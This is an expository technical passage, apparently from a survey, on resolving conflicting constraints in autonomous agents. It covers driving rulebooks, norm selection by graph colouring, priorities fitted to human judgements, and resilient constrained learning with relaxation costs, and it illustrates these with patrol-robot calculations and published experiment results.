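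With N classes, the controller must try 2ᴺ sets of classes in the worst case, or 4,096 for a dozen classes. N tests would be enough if relaxing an extra class could never make a solvable problem unsolvable. Starting with the most important class, the controller could test whether that class can stay in force while all the less important ones are relaxed, keep that decision, and move to the next class. This method resembles the deletion filter for finding a minimal conflict. It might fail for Xiao and colleagues' controller, which plans one short interval at a time, because a relaxation early in the trip could lead the car into a state where the problem has no solution.

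A relaxed rule still affects the policy, because the controller adds the square of the rule's violation, times a weight, to the cost it minimises. The result therefore depends on the weights as well as the ranking. Suppose the patrol robot keeps the 0.6 minimum for zone 1 and relaxes the one for zone 2. With a weight of 1, it maximises p0 − (0.6 − p2)², which gives the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The strictly ranked policy, (0, 0.6, 0.4), requires a weight of at least 2.5.

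Xiao and colleagues tested the controller in three simulated driving scenarios with eight rules. In each, the car could not satisfy all the rules, but relaxing the least important one, the minimum speed, was enough. In the first scenario, the car slowed to keep its distance from a parked vehicle and a moving one, which gave a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the third scenario, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle and stayed there. This was the best result under the ranking, since the car broke only the least important rule. Xiao and colleagues thought this result might be undesirable, so they also relaxed the class containing lane keeping and comfort, and the car drove around the vehicle. In effect, they overruled their own ranking, which suggests that it did not express what they wanted. A limit on how long the car may stand still, ranked above lane keeping, would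 have expressed it better.

They also used the ranking to judge trajectories drawn by hand, failing any trajectory if the controller could find a better one. One trajectory scored 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping. It failed because the controller found another that kept the clearance, even though the alternative scored 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed. This is the usual drawback of a strict ranking, and Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for close cases.

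### Choosing which norms to drop

Another approach is to choose a compatible set of norms before the agent starts work. Joyce's master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020), represents each norm as a point in a graph and joins two points with a line if their norms conflict. An algorithm then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour. Norms of the same colour never conflict, so the agent can keep all the norms of one colour and drop the rest.

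To choose a colour, the method scores each colour by how often its norms take precedence over the norms they conflict with. The designer decides whether precedence goes to newer norms, norms from a higher authority, or more specific norms. The method then adds back any norm that doesn't conflict with the norms of the chosen colour.

Joyce proves that the chosen set is admissible in the sense used in argumentation theory, which means that no two of its members attack each other and that the set counterattacks anything that attacks a member. The dissertation treats every conflict as mutual, so each norm automatically counterattacks its attackers. Admissibility here therefore requires only that the set be free of conflict.

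The colours can also link unrelated choices. In Joyce's example, a shop worker called Andy is subject to six norms. A ban on disclosing confidential information conflicts with a duty to share information with a partner company, and a duty to answer the phone conflicts with a duty to serve customers at the till. If the algorithm gives the ban and the phone duty the same colour, Andy cannot both obey the ban and serve customers at the till, although those two norms are compatible.

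A later version of the algorithm curtails norms instead of dropping them, suspending the weaker norm only when the stronger one applies and can be followed. For example, a duty to work from 9:00 to 17:00 and a duty to take lunch from 12:00 to 13:00 can both remain in force if the work duty excludes the lunch hour. If the lunch duty is curtailed instead, it has no effect, because the lunch hour falls entirely within working hours.

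In random tests with 16 norms, the basic method kept more norms than dropping conflicting ones at random. Adding norms back increased the number further when the method used a preference order, but didn't increase the total importance score of the norms it kept. Joyce did not test the version with curtailment.

The graph records only conflicts between pairs of rules, so the method would keep all three patrol rules that each require 40% of the robot's time, even though together they require 120%. A designer would also need to test whether the rules are jointly feasible.

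### Fitting priorities to human judgements

All these methods need priorities to be supplied. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) adjust them to match people's judgements of driving. They formalise 19 driving rules, which have more than 10³⁵ possible partial rankings, so they rank seven groups of rules instead. Their algorithm starts from a default order, tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with people's choices, and repeats until no swap helps.

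The human judgements came from Reasonable Crowd, an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people compared pairs of possible trajectories. The dataset could not support the rules on progress and passenger comfort, which left five groups of rules. The default order, from most to least important, was immediate safety, staying on the correct part of the road, safety margins, predictability to other road users, and precautions against possible future dangers.

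This order matched the majority preference in 80.9% of comparisons without being fitted to the data. A random forest trained on the data reached 82.3%, logistic regression 79.1% and an earlier rulebook 78.4%. These differences are small, since the figures varied by about two percentage points between repeated splits of the data. The median annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, roughly three percentage points more often than the default order did.

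Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate order to each scenario, always keeping immediate safety at the top. Agreement rose to 85.97%, or 85.08% if the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups. They report no separate test data for these figures. The four remaining groups can be arranged in 24 orders per scenario, and picking the best one after seeing the answers cannot lower agreement. Some of the five-point gain may therefore be chance, and it is not evidence that the fitted orders would predict new judgements better than people do.

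The change has a clear explanation, however, in one scenario, where several pedestrians walk close to the car and the default order makes it swerve to keep its distance. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Ranking predictability above safety margins reproduces that choice, but Chang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to distinguish violations the car causes from those that others cause, as Censi and colleagues did for collisions. If people chose as they did because the pedestrians were responsible, the new order could be wrong when the car is the one driving too close.

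The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car to stay on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

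## Relaxing constraints by learned amounts: the resilient equilibrium

Rankings and rulebooks keep the limits fixed and decide which violations matter less. A designer can also set a nominal limit for each constraint, penalize loosening it, and let training determine how much to loosen each one. *Resilient Control* (Chamon, Amice and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for machines such as drones. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) extended it to supervised learning, and *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extended it to CMDPs. The word "resilient" comes from ecology, where it describes an ecosystem that survives a disruption by changing how it works.

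### The value of relaxation

Let uᵢ be the relaxation of constraint i, the amount by which its limit loosens. It is always zero or more. The value of relaxation is the best reward that any policy can earn under the loosened limits:

V(u) = max R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ + uᵢ for every i

A requirement written as a minimum drops from τᵢ to τᵢ − uᵢ instead. If no policy meets the loosened limits, V(u) is minus infinity.

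When both patrol minimums are 0.6, the robot has to spend 0.6 − u1 of its time in zone 1 and 0.6 − u2 in zone 2, and it can spend the rest in zone 0. So

V(u) = u1 + u2 − 0.2

provided that the relaxations add up to at least 0.2 and neither is above 0.6. If they add up to less than 0.2, the rules still conflict. Loosening a rule by more than 0.6 gains nothing, because the robot may already ignore that zone.

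Loosening a limit never lowers V, since every policy that met the old limits also meets the new ones. V is also concave in the limits, although the reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

Ding and colleagues prove this by averaging occupancy measures, the argument behind the zero duality gap in the section on Lagrange multipliers. The averaged policy meets the averaged limits and earns the averaged reward, so for any two relaxations u and v:

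V((u + v)/2) ≥ (V(u) + V(v))/2

The same argument holds for unequal weights. It requires the averaged policy to be available, so it can fail if the designer allows only deterministic policies or uses too small a network.

In supervised learning, Hounie and colleagues have to assume the matching property. It holds if the losses and the set of allowed prediction functions are convex. It can also hold for non-convex losses if there are finitely many labels, no single input has positive probability, and any function that equals one allowed function on some inputs and another on the rest is also allowed.

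### The price of relaxation and the equilibrium

If only reward mattered, dropping every limit would be best, so the designer adds a relaxation cost h(u), which is zero when nothing is loosened and increases with each uᵢ. This cost is smooth and convex, so each further unit of loosening adds at least as much to it as the one before.

A resilient equilibrium is a relaxation at which the marginal reward from loosening each limit equals its marginal cost:

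∂V/∂uᵢ = ∂h/∂uᵢ for every i

Loosening the limits a little further, or tightening them a little, would not increase the reward minus the cost.

In a finite CMDP, V consists of flat pieces, like the value of any linear program, so its slope changes in jumps. At a kink, a vector g counts as a slope of V if the plane with that slope touches V at u and lies on or above it everywhere else:

V(v) ≤ V(u) + Σ gᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ) for every v

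The equilibrium condition is then that the slope of h is one of these slopes.

The papers use different sign conventions. Hounie and colleagues also loosen limits with u ≥ 0, but they minimise a loss, so their optimal value falls as u grows, and V(u) here is the negative of that value. Ding and colleagues write the constraints as minimums and perturb them by ξ = −u, so a negative ξ loosens a limit and a positive one tightens it. With the quadratic costs in Ding and colleagues' experiments, tightening a limit adds cost and cannot add reward, so requiring u ≥ 0 excludes no better solution. Their definition calls h concave, but their proofs need it to be convex.

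Hounie and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with a single constraint and a cost of u²/2. The relaxation is close to zero if the nominal limit is easy to meet, substantial if the limit is barely feasible, and at least large enough to make the limit feasible if it is infeasible. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which case applies.

### Solving for the policy and the relaxation together

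The definition is hard to use directly, because nobody knows V before solving the problem. Fortunately, an equivalent problem treats the relaxation as one more thing to optimise:

maximise R(π) − h(u) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ + uᵢ for every i

over both the policy and u ≥ 0. For any fixed u, the best policy earns V(u), so this amounts to maximising V(u) − h(u). That function is concave, so u maximises it exactly when no small change improves it, which is the equilibrium condition.

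The same reasoning shows that an equilibrium exists because costs are bounded. Beyond some point a limit no longer restricts anything, and loosening it further only increases h. We therefore only need to search a bounded region, where V(u) − h(u) has a maximum. If h is strictly convex (quadratic, for example), there is only one equilibrium relaxation, although several policies may be equally good under it.

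For a given policy, the u with the lowest h that makes the policy acceptable is its shortfall on each constraint, so the joint problem is equivalent to maximising the reward minus h applied to the shortfalls. Hounie and colleagues stress that their method differs from adding the constraint losses to the objective with fixed weights. This is true unless h is linear, but it is still a penalty method in this broader sense. The separate u is useful because standard reinforcement learning needs an objective that adds up over steps. The square of an expected shortfall doesn't add up this way, but keeping u separate lets the policy be trained on the reward minus multiplier-weighted costs, which does.

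### Multipliers as the slope of the relaxation cost

Another way to find the equilibrium is to look for a relaxation at which each Lagrange multiplier equals the slope of h:

λᵢ = ∂h/∂uᵢ for every i

To see why this is enough, suppose that λ holds the optimal multipliers for the limits loosened by u. Let v be any other relaxation and π_v its best policy. Without a duality gap, no policy can score above V(u) on the Lagrangian with these multipliers, so

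V(u) ≥ R(π_v) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π_v) − dᵢ − uᵢ) ≥ V(v) − Σ λᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ)

The last step holds because π_v earns V(v) and its cost is at most dᵢ + vᵢ. The multipliers are therefore a slope of V at u. If they also equal the slope of h, convexity gives

h(v) ≥ h(u) + Σ λᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ)

Adding the two inequalities gives V(u) − h(u) ≥ V(v) − h(v), so no other relaxation does better.

For the quadratic cost h = a(u1² + u2² + …), the slope is 2auᵢ, so uᵢ = λᵢ/(2a). A learner that already keeps multipliers can compute each relaxation from them. When a multiplier rises because its limit is hard to meet, the limit loosens in proportion, which slows any further rise in the multiplier.

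The equality can fail for a limit that is not relaxed, because the multiplier may be smaller than the slope of h when uᵢ = 0. If h is quadratic, its slope at uᵢ = 0 is zero, so the equality holds for every limit. The existence proof in *Resilient Constrained Learning* takes this slope to be zero in general, which is wrong when h is linear, but the result still holds if the condition becomes λᵢ ≤ ∂h/∂uᵢ wherever uᵢ = 0.

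*Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) goes further and eliminates u. With the quadratic cost above, substituting uᵢ = λᵢ/(2a) into the Lagrangian adds the term Σ λᵢ²/(4a). Training chooses the multipliers that minimise the Lagrangian, so this term discourages large ones. Yu and colleagues, in the work on steadier multipliers described earlier, penalised the multiplier in the same way and then had to correct a bias that left the policy slightly over its limit. That bias is a relaxation, and with a = 5 and patrol minimums of 0.3, it is the 0.1 by which both zones fell short in the earlier example.

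### A weaker need for strict feasibility

Slater's condition requires a policy that satisfies the original limits with slack, which a designer with conflicting rules doesn't have. The joint problem requires only a policy that satisfies some loosened version of the limits. Because costs are bounded, such a policy always exists if every limit is loosened far enough.

This also bounds the multipliers. Suppose a policy π′ clears the limits loosened by u′ with a margin of at least c on each. Ding and colleagues show that, at the equilibrium relaxation u,

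Σ λᵢ ≤ [ V(u) − h(u) − R(π′) + h(u′) ] / c

In the patrol with minimums of 0.6 and a = 10, V(u) − h(u) = −0.2 at the equilibrium. If both minimums are loosened by 0.2, to 0.4, the policy (0, 0.5, 0.5) meets them with a margin of 0.1. For this relaxation h(u) = 0.8, and the policy's reward is 0, so the multipliers can add up to at most (−0.2 + 0.8)/0.1 = 6. At the equilibrium they add up to 4. Without relaxation, the multipliers for the same two rules grew without limit in ordinary training.

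### The patrol robot with two minimums of 0.6

With h = a(u1² + u2²), loosening rule i increases the robot's reward at a rate of 1 and increases h at a rate of 2auᵢ. Setting these rates equal gives uᵢ = 1/(2a), provided this is between 0.1, the smallest equal relaxation that makes the rules compatible, and 0.6, where a minimum disappears.

| a | Each relaxation | Each multiplier | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
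| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | (0.05, 0.475, 0.475) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

At a = 1, relaxation is penalized so lightly that the robot spends most of its time collecting reward. At a = 4, it spends only 5% of its time in zone 0. At a = 10, the formula would give a relaxation of only 0.05, but the minimums would then add up to 1.1, more than the total time available, so each relaxation stays at 0.1.

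That happens for every a of 5 or more. Raising a further increases the multipliers, which equal 0.2a, but the policy remains the one with the smallest worst shortfall. Both minimums are then effectively 0.5, as in the first section, where multipliers of 1 and 1,000 were equally valid. The relaxation cost removes this ambiguity because only one of the valid multipliers equals the slope of h.

If h weights the two relaxations differently, the robot relaxes the rules by different amounts. With h = 4u1² + u2², the relaxations are 0.125 and 0.5, and the policy is (0.425, 0.475, 0.1). The robot nearly keeps the rule for zone 1, mostly gives up the rule for zone 2, and spends the rest of its time in zone 0.

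### Linear prices

The simplest relaxation cost is linear, h = γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + …, where each γ is a fixed weight. The joint problem then maximises the reward minus the weighted sum of the shortfalls. Hounie and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary weighted sum of reward and costs if no constraint has slack at the solution. The language-model method with a fixed penalty weight, described in the section on Lagrange multipliers, works the same way.

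In the patrol, suppose both prices are γ. As long as neither zone gets more than 0.6, the objective is

p0 − γ(0.6 − p1) − γ(0.6 − p2) = (1 − γ) p0 − 0.2γ

If γ is below 1, the robot never leaves zone 0. If γ is above 1, it minimises the total shortfall, which leaves the split between zones 1 and 2 undetermined, as in the section on infeasibility. A linear cost is not strictly convex, so the equilibrium need not be unique, and how the two rules share the shortfall then depends on how training breaks ties. If the cost per unit of shortfall differs even slightly between the rules, the whole shortfall goes to the rule with the lower cost. A quadratic cost avoids both extremes because a second unit of shortfall on one rule adds more cost than the first unit on another.

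A linear cost fixes the multipliers of the loosened limits, but the relaxations still depend on the problem, as they do in the patrol. Chamon and colleagues remark that a linear cost makes the relaxations independent of circumstances, as though the designer had fixed them in advance, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. They assume a strongly convex cost in their theorems, which excludes the linear case.

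### Loosening the most expensive rule

When every limit has the same penalty coefficient a for relaxing it, uᵢ = λᵢ/(2a), so the limits that require giving up the most reward are loosened the most. Hounie and colleagues regard this as natural. But a multiplier measures how much reward the agent gives up to follow a rule, not how much harm breaking the rule would do.

Suppose zone 1 is across a road, so every step there takes an extra step of travel, and zones 1 and 2 each have a minimum of 0.2. These rules are compatible and leave 40% of the robot's time for zone 0. Lowering the minimum for zone 1 by 0.1 frees 0.2 of the robot's time, so its multiplier is 2, while the multiplier for zone 2 is 1. With a = 10, the minimum for zone 1 falls to 0.1 and that for zone 2 to 0.15. Even if zone 1 contains the fuel tanks, the robot neglects it more than zone 2, simply because it is further away.

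Whether this is a fault depends on why the limit is hard to meet. In one application from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, the constraints require an image classifier to still work on rotated, shifted or rescaled images. If the data lack one of these symmetries, the matching constraint is hard to satisfy, and loosening it corrects a mistaken requirement. *Feasible Learning* limits the loss on every training example, and the difficulty there often comes from a mislabelled example.

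In another application in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, several clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and each constraint keeps one client's loss from rising far above the average. It is harder to keep the loss low for clients with more data from rare classes, so their limits loosen most, although the constraints were meant to protect clients like these. The method cannot distinguish a mistaken limit from a justified one that greatly worsens the objective, because both have a large multiplier, so a person has to check which limits have loosened and why.

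One reply is to penalize relaxation more heavily for some constraints than for others, which lets the designer express importance separately from difficulty. The heavier penalties have to be high enough to outweigh the difference in multipliers. In the road example, the penalty for zone 1 would have to be twice the penalty for zone 2 just to make the two relaxations equal.

A high quadratic penalty also never protects a rule completely when the rules conflict. With minimums of 0.6 and penalty weights of 40 and 10, the robot's policy is (0, 0.56, 0.44), so zone 1 still accounts for a fifth of the total shortfall. A strict ranking with zone 1 first would meet its minimum in full, giving (0, 0.6, 0.4).

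### Exempting hard rules

If some rules must not be relaxed, the designer can fix uᵢ at zero for those rules and penalize relaxing only the others. In the patrol, doing this for the zone 1 rule gives the same problem as the rulebook controller of Xiao and colleagues when it keeps that rule and relaxes the one for zone 2. The robot therefore follows the strict ranking only if the penalty a for zone 2 is at least 2.5.

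The exempt rules have to be compatible with one another. If the designer exempts both minimums of 0.6, neither can be loosened and the original conflict returns. When the process is small and known, a linear program can check whether the exempt rules are compatible before training. Ideally, some policy should also satisfy all the exempt rules by a margin, because loosening the other limits cannot provide that margin, and without it the multipliers may again have no upper bound.

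Chamon and colleagues make the same distinction between critical and nominal requirements, and say that relaxation does not replace strict enforcement of critical ones. They allow a small chance that a disturbance breaks even the critical requirements, and represent this with a fixed penalty for any violation. Because the penalty jumps from zero to its full amount, the problem is no longer convex, and they leave its solution to later work. In a CMDP, fixing uᵢ at zero avoids this difficulty, because the limits then apply to expected totals and the problem stays concave.

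For the same reason, a rule that is exempt from relaxation still limits only an average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such limits soft constraints. For example, a limit of "at most 0.01 expected collisions" still allows collisions, even if it is never relaxed.

### Loosening limits that were feasible

Under a quadratic cost, the agent also loosens limits it could have met. With patrol minimums of 0.3, the robot can meet both and earn 0.4. At a = 4, it instead loosens each minimum by 0.125, to 0.175, and earns 0.65. At a = 1, it drops both minimums and never leaves zone 0. Any limit with a positive multiplier loosens at least slightly, because the first small step of relaxation adds almost nothing to the cost.

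Chamon and colleagues accept this. In one simulation, a four-rotor drone exceeded its thrust limit at the start of a flight to shorten its path. They call such violations unnecessary yet beneficial, but add that if the limit comes from the hardware, only the strict solution is practical.

A better argument for loosening feasible limits applies when the learner estimates them from data. Hounie and colleagues construct a problem with four candidate models, where the correct model meets two limits exactly. Sampling error almost always makes it appear to violate one of them slightly, so a learner that strictly enforces the estimated limits rejects it. Loosening the limits too far admits a wrong model with a lower loss, 1/32 instead of 1/16. Suppose the learner adds half the sum of the squared relaxations to the objective. With enough data, the correct model needs almost no relaxation, so the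 added term is close to zero. The wrong model needs a relaxation of about 0.5, which adds about 0.125, more than the 0.03 difference in loss. The learner therefore picks the correct model with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

A designer who wants to leave feasible limits alone can give h a positive slope at zero. In the patrol, the cost

h = u1 + u2 + a(u1² + u2²)

keeps minimums of 0.3 where they are for any positive a, because the first unit of loosening already costs as much as it earns. With minimums of 0.6, it still splits the shortfall equally and gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). The linear part has to be at least as large as the multipliers of the feasible problem, so the designer needs some idea of how large those are.

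Another option is to choose the relaxation without considering the reward. The problem in *Feasible Learning* has no reward, only limits on the losses, and the method minimises the relaxation needed to make those limits compatible. Limits that are already compatible do not change, and the coefficient a has no effect on the solution. A CMDP designer could first find the smallest relaxation that makes the rules compatible, then maximise reward under the new limits. This ranks all the rules above the reward, so it has the drawbacks of a strict ranking.

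### Prices that depend on units

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the equilibrium, but multiplying the reward does. At a = 4, multiplying the patrol reward by 4 raises each relaxation from 0.125 to 0.5 and changes the policy from (0.05, 0.475, 0.475) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A designer who rescales rewards to make training smoother therefore has to multiply h by the same factor to keep the same equilibrium.

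The units of a constraint matter even more under a quadratic cost. If the robot records time in zone 2 as a percentage instead of a share, the same relaxation is numerically 100 times as large, and the designer must divide its coefficient in the cost by 10,000 to keep the same equilibrium.

Discounting has a similar effect. In a one-state process like the patrol, a discounted total is the average per step divided by 1 − γ. Using totals instead of averages therefore divides the reward by 1 − γ and the squared relaxation by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, a weight of 1 on the squared relaxation with discounted totals acts like a weight of 100 with averages. At γ = 0.995, it acts like a weight of 200.

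The relaxation cost does not remove these problems, which also occur with fixed weights. It does give the designer a clearer record of the outcome, because each rule has a nominal limit and a relaxation after training. The designer can see, for instance, that a minimum of 0.6 became 0.475.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Optimisation researchers have long used penalties to limit how far constraints are loosened. The elastic programs that Chinneck describes (see the section on infeasibility) give each constraint a slack variable and minimise the total slack. Goal programming, an older method from operations research, sets a target for each objective and minimises a weighted sum of the deviations from the targets. Both usually apply a fixed penalty per unit of slack or deviation, so they have the same ties and abrupt switches as a linear penalty on relaxation.

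In machine learning, the closest ancestor is the soft-margin support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The original hard-margin version requires every training example to lie on the correct side of the gap, which is impossible if the classes overlap. The soft-margin version lets example i miss its requirement by uᵢ and solves

minimise ½‖θ‖² + γ Σ uᵢ subject to 1 − yᵢ θ·xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i

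where θ defines the boundary, xᵢ is the example and yᵢ is its class, written as 1 or −1. Hounie and colleagues identify this as a resilient problem with a linear cost. Every example that misses its requirement has a multiplier of exactly γ, and the others have multipliers between 0 and γ.

*Resilient Control* treats the relaxation as part of the solution, whereas many solvers add slack variables only to find a feasible starting point and then try to drive the slack to zero. The controller faces a random disturbance, and each requirement has a separate relaxation for every value the disturbance might take, unlike in a CMDP with one number per limit. At the equilibrium, the marginal gain in performance equals the slope of h times the probability density of that disturbance. With a quadratic h, the relaxation is proportional to the multiplier divided by the density, so the controller may violate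 requirements by more under rare disturbances than under common ones.

One example in that paper is a shepherd whose field of view covers 90% of the area where the sheep may wander. A conventional robust plan, which is allowed to fail with probability 0.2, keeps the shepherd as close to home as that probability permits. The resilient plan moves the shepherd farther from home, to the centre, so that a sheep outside the field of view is never far outside it. In another example, a drone has to push a box of unknown weight out of its way. It exceeds its thrust limit to push a medium box most of the way, but with a heavy box it stops short of its target instead.

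The CMDP version relaxes each limit by a single amount, which applies to the average over everything that happens to the agent. Letting the patrol robot neglect zone 1 during a rare emergency while holding it to the full minimum the rest of the time requires separate constraints for the two situations.

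## Algorithms and experiments for resilient constrained learning

A learner can find the resilient equilibrium with a small addition to ordinary primal-dual training. It keeps a relaxation alongside each multiplier and updates both. In reinforcement learning, the published tests use only small processes with known dynamics. Most of the experimental evidence comes from supervised learning and radio networks.

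### The three-part update

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The learner improves its policy on the priced reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ, as before.
2. It changes each relaxation: uᵢ ← max(0, uᵢ + η (λᵢ − ∂h/∂uᵢ)).
3. It changes each multiplier: λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ − uᵢ)).

A limit loosens when its multiplier is above the marginal relaxation cost and tightens when the multiplier is below it. This update needs no data, only the multiplier and the formula for the relaxation cost h.

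Suppose both patrol minimums are 0.6, h is 10(u1² + u2²) and η is 0.03. In the first step, Ding and colleagues add η times each action's value to its probability, then move to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The robot starts with equal shares of time in the three zones and with all multipliers and relaxations at zero. In the first round only zone 0 has any value, so the shares become (0.353, 0.323, 0.323). Zones 1 and 2 each started 0.267 short of their minimums, so both multipliers rise to 0.008. In the second round the multipliers rise to 0.016 and the relaxations rise from zero to 0.00024.

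### Why the multipliers stop growing

For a quadratic cost with coefficient a, the best relaxation for a given multiplier is λᵢ/(2a). *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) substitutes this value into the multiplier update, which becomes

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ − λᵢ/(2a)))

The last term reduces a larger multiplier by more in each round. If no policy can exceed a limit by more than B, and η is at most 2a, a multiplier that starts at zero can never pass 2aB, however badly the policy step works. In the patrol the shortfall is at most 0.6, so at a = 10 neither multiplier can pass 12.

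With ordinary updates and a step size of 0.1, the two patrol multipliers add up to 21.7 after 1,000 rounds and keep rising. With the leak, their sum is 3.99 after 1,000 rounds and levels off at 4, where the leak cancels the unavoidable total shortfall of 0.2. The robot still alternates between zones 1 and 2 because the relaxation cost doesn't break ties between policies.

If the learner changes the relaxation gradually, as in the three-step version, and the policy is held fixed, the relaxation and its multiplier converge only if the step size η is below both 2a and roughly 1/a. If η is too large and relaxation is lightly penalized, the two oscillate with growing amplitude. When relaxation is heavily penalized, too large a step makes each update to the relaxation overshoot by more than the error it corrects.

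### Two algorithms and their guarantees

Ding and colleagues call the three-part update ResPG-PD, for resilient policy gradient primal-dual. They cap each multiplier at twice the bound derived in the last section from a policy that satisfies some loosened limits with room to spare. If that policy meets only very loose limits, the cap may be far higher than necessary.

After T rounds with a step size of 1/√T, two averages are at most a constant divided by √T: the gap to the best reward minus relaxation cost, and the violation of each constraint. Halving the bounds therefore takes four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes

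- finitely many states and actions, with exact values for every policy;
- a policy that is strictly feasible for some relaxation;
- a relaxation cost whose slope changes at a bounded rate L.

For m constraints and a bound of C on the multipliers, the violation summed over the constraints is at most

[ (8 + (L + 1)²) m/C + mC ] / [ (1 − γ)² √T ]

With two constraints, γ = 0.9 and a relaxation cost of 0.1(u1² + u2²), this is at least 3.9 after 100,000 rounds, whatever C is. The discounted totals are at most 10. The theorem shows that the method eventually converges, but a designer can't use it to work out how long to train.

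Ding and colleagues suggest selecting the best policy from the run, but the bounds on the averages don't guarantee that any one policy is both feasible and nearly optimal. A patrol robot that alternates between zones 1 and 2 from round to round meets two loosened minimums of 0.5 on average, but its policy in each round misses one of them by 0.5. Picking one of the T policies at random for each deployment would preserve the bounds in expectation.

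Their second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, adds the optimistic updates from the section on Lagrange multipliers, which take a provisional step before each real one. Its guarantee covers the last policy. The squared distance from the policy, relaxations and multipliers to the set of solutions shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, so getting within ε of the best objective takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. This is slower than the earlier optimistic method without relaxation, whose error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

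The stronger result needs stronger assumptions. Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, all optimal policies must visit the states in the same proportions, and the relaxation cost must be strongly convex, which rules out a linear cost. The step size must also stay below a limit that depends on the problem. According to one corollary, the constrained totals converge to their relaxed limits, but this cannot be true when a limit has slack. The proof does support the weaker claim that any shortfall shrinks to zero.

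Both theorems measure violation against the relaxed limits, not the original ones. In the patrol with a = 0.5, each minimum is relaxed by its full 0.6 and the robot never leaves zone 0. Its violation of the relaxed limits is zero even though it neglects both zones completely. A low violation from a resilient method therefore means little unless the relaxations are reported with it.

### Three small reinforcement learning experiments

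In their first experiment, Ding and colleagues used a randomly generated CMDP with 20 states, five actions and one constraint. In their worked example, the constrained total had to reach 8, but no policy could get above 5.56, so the constraint had to be relaxed by at least 2.44. They compared both algorithms with an exact solution from a quadratic program, using relaxation costs of αu² with α at 0.03, 0.2 and 1.

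ResOPG-PD converged for all three values of the cost α, and a higher α gave a smaller relaxation. ResPG-PD converged for the two higher values but kept oscillating at α = 0.03. This matches the rule that the step size η must be below 2α, since η was 0.2 and only the lowest α breaks the rule. This step size was also more than twice the largest that the last-iterate theorem allows with five actions, so the theorem doesn't explain why ResOPG-PD converged here.

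The second experiment used the three-location monitoring problem that the patrol example simplifies. The agent earned 1 per step in location 0. Each step counted as 1 in location 1 and 1.2 in location 2, and with γ = 0.9 the agent needed discounted totals of 7 and 9 there, equivalent to 70% and 75% of its time. Both algorithms loosened these minimums enough to make them compatible. ResPG-PD often oscillated even with a step size of 0.005, probably because the solution requires a randomised policy, while ResOPG-PD came close to the exact optimum.

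With the paper's relaxation cost of 0.1(u1² + u2²), solving the equilibrium conditions by hand gives relaxations of 5 and 4.17. The agent then has to spend only 20% and 40% of its time in the two monitored locations, and it spends the other 40% in location 0. Relaxations of about 2.9 and 2.4 would have been enough to make the limits compatible, and the rest serves only to increase reward.

One limit loosens more than the other because each step in location 2 counts as 1.2. If it counted as 1 and the location's minimum were 7.5, still 75% of the time, both limits would loosen by about 4.7. Ding and colleagues say the difference shows that the relaxations adapt to the difficulty of the constraints, but neither location is harder to monitor.

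The third experiment used the same infeasible minimums on a 10-by-10 grid with three areas to monitor and four possible moves. It also included a run of ResOPG-PD without relaxation. The policy from that run never monitored the rewarded area, whereas the resilient policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

When two minimums already need more time than the agent has, a designer who ranks the constraints above the reward would want the agent to spend no time in the rewarded area, as it did under the ordinary method. The resilient agent earned more because the penalty for relaxing the constraints was low enough for it to trade some monitoring for reward.

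The largest process in these tests has 100 states, none has more than two constraints, and the algorithms use known transition probabilities instead of learning from experience. The tests show that the updates can find the equilibrium, but not how well the method works with noisy estimates, neural network policies or dozens of constraints.

### When the relaxed requirement was a mistake

The supervised version from Hounie and colleagues trains a neural network on sampled data for several gradient steps, then updates the relaxations and multipliers. Their bound on the error from using a finite sample grows with the sum of the multipliers, so keeping the multipliers small should also help the trained model meet its requirements on new data.

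One test used altered versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each version applied one kind of random change to every image: rotation, shifting or rescaling. The classifier had to keep its loss below 0.1 under all three kinds of change, so some of the requirements didn't fit the data. The limits that matched the change applied to the dataset loosened much less than the others. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

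| Method | Rotated up to 180° | Rotated up to 90° | Shifted | Rescaled | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 94.49 | 96.25 | 94.64 | 97.47 | 98.45 |
| Fixed limits | 94.55 | 96.90 | 93.74 | 97.92 | 98.74 |
| Resilient | 95.38 | 97.19 | 95.21 | 98.20 | 98.86 |
| Augerino | 97.78 | 96.38 | 94.65 | 97.53 | 98.44 |

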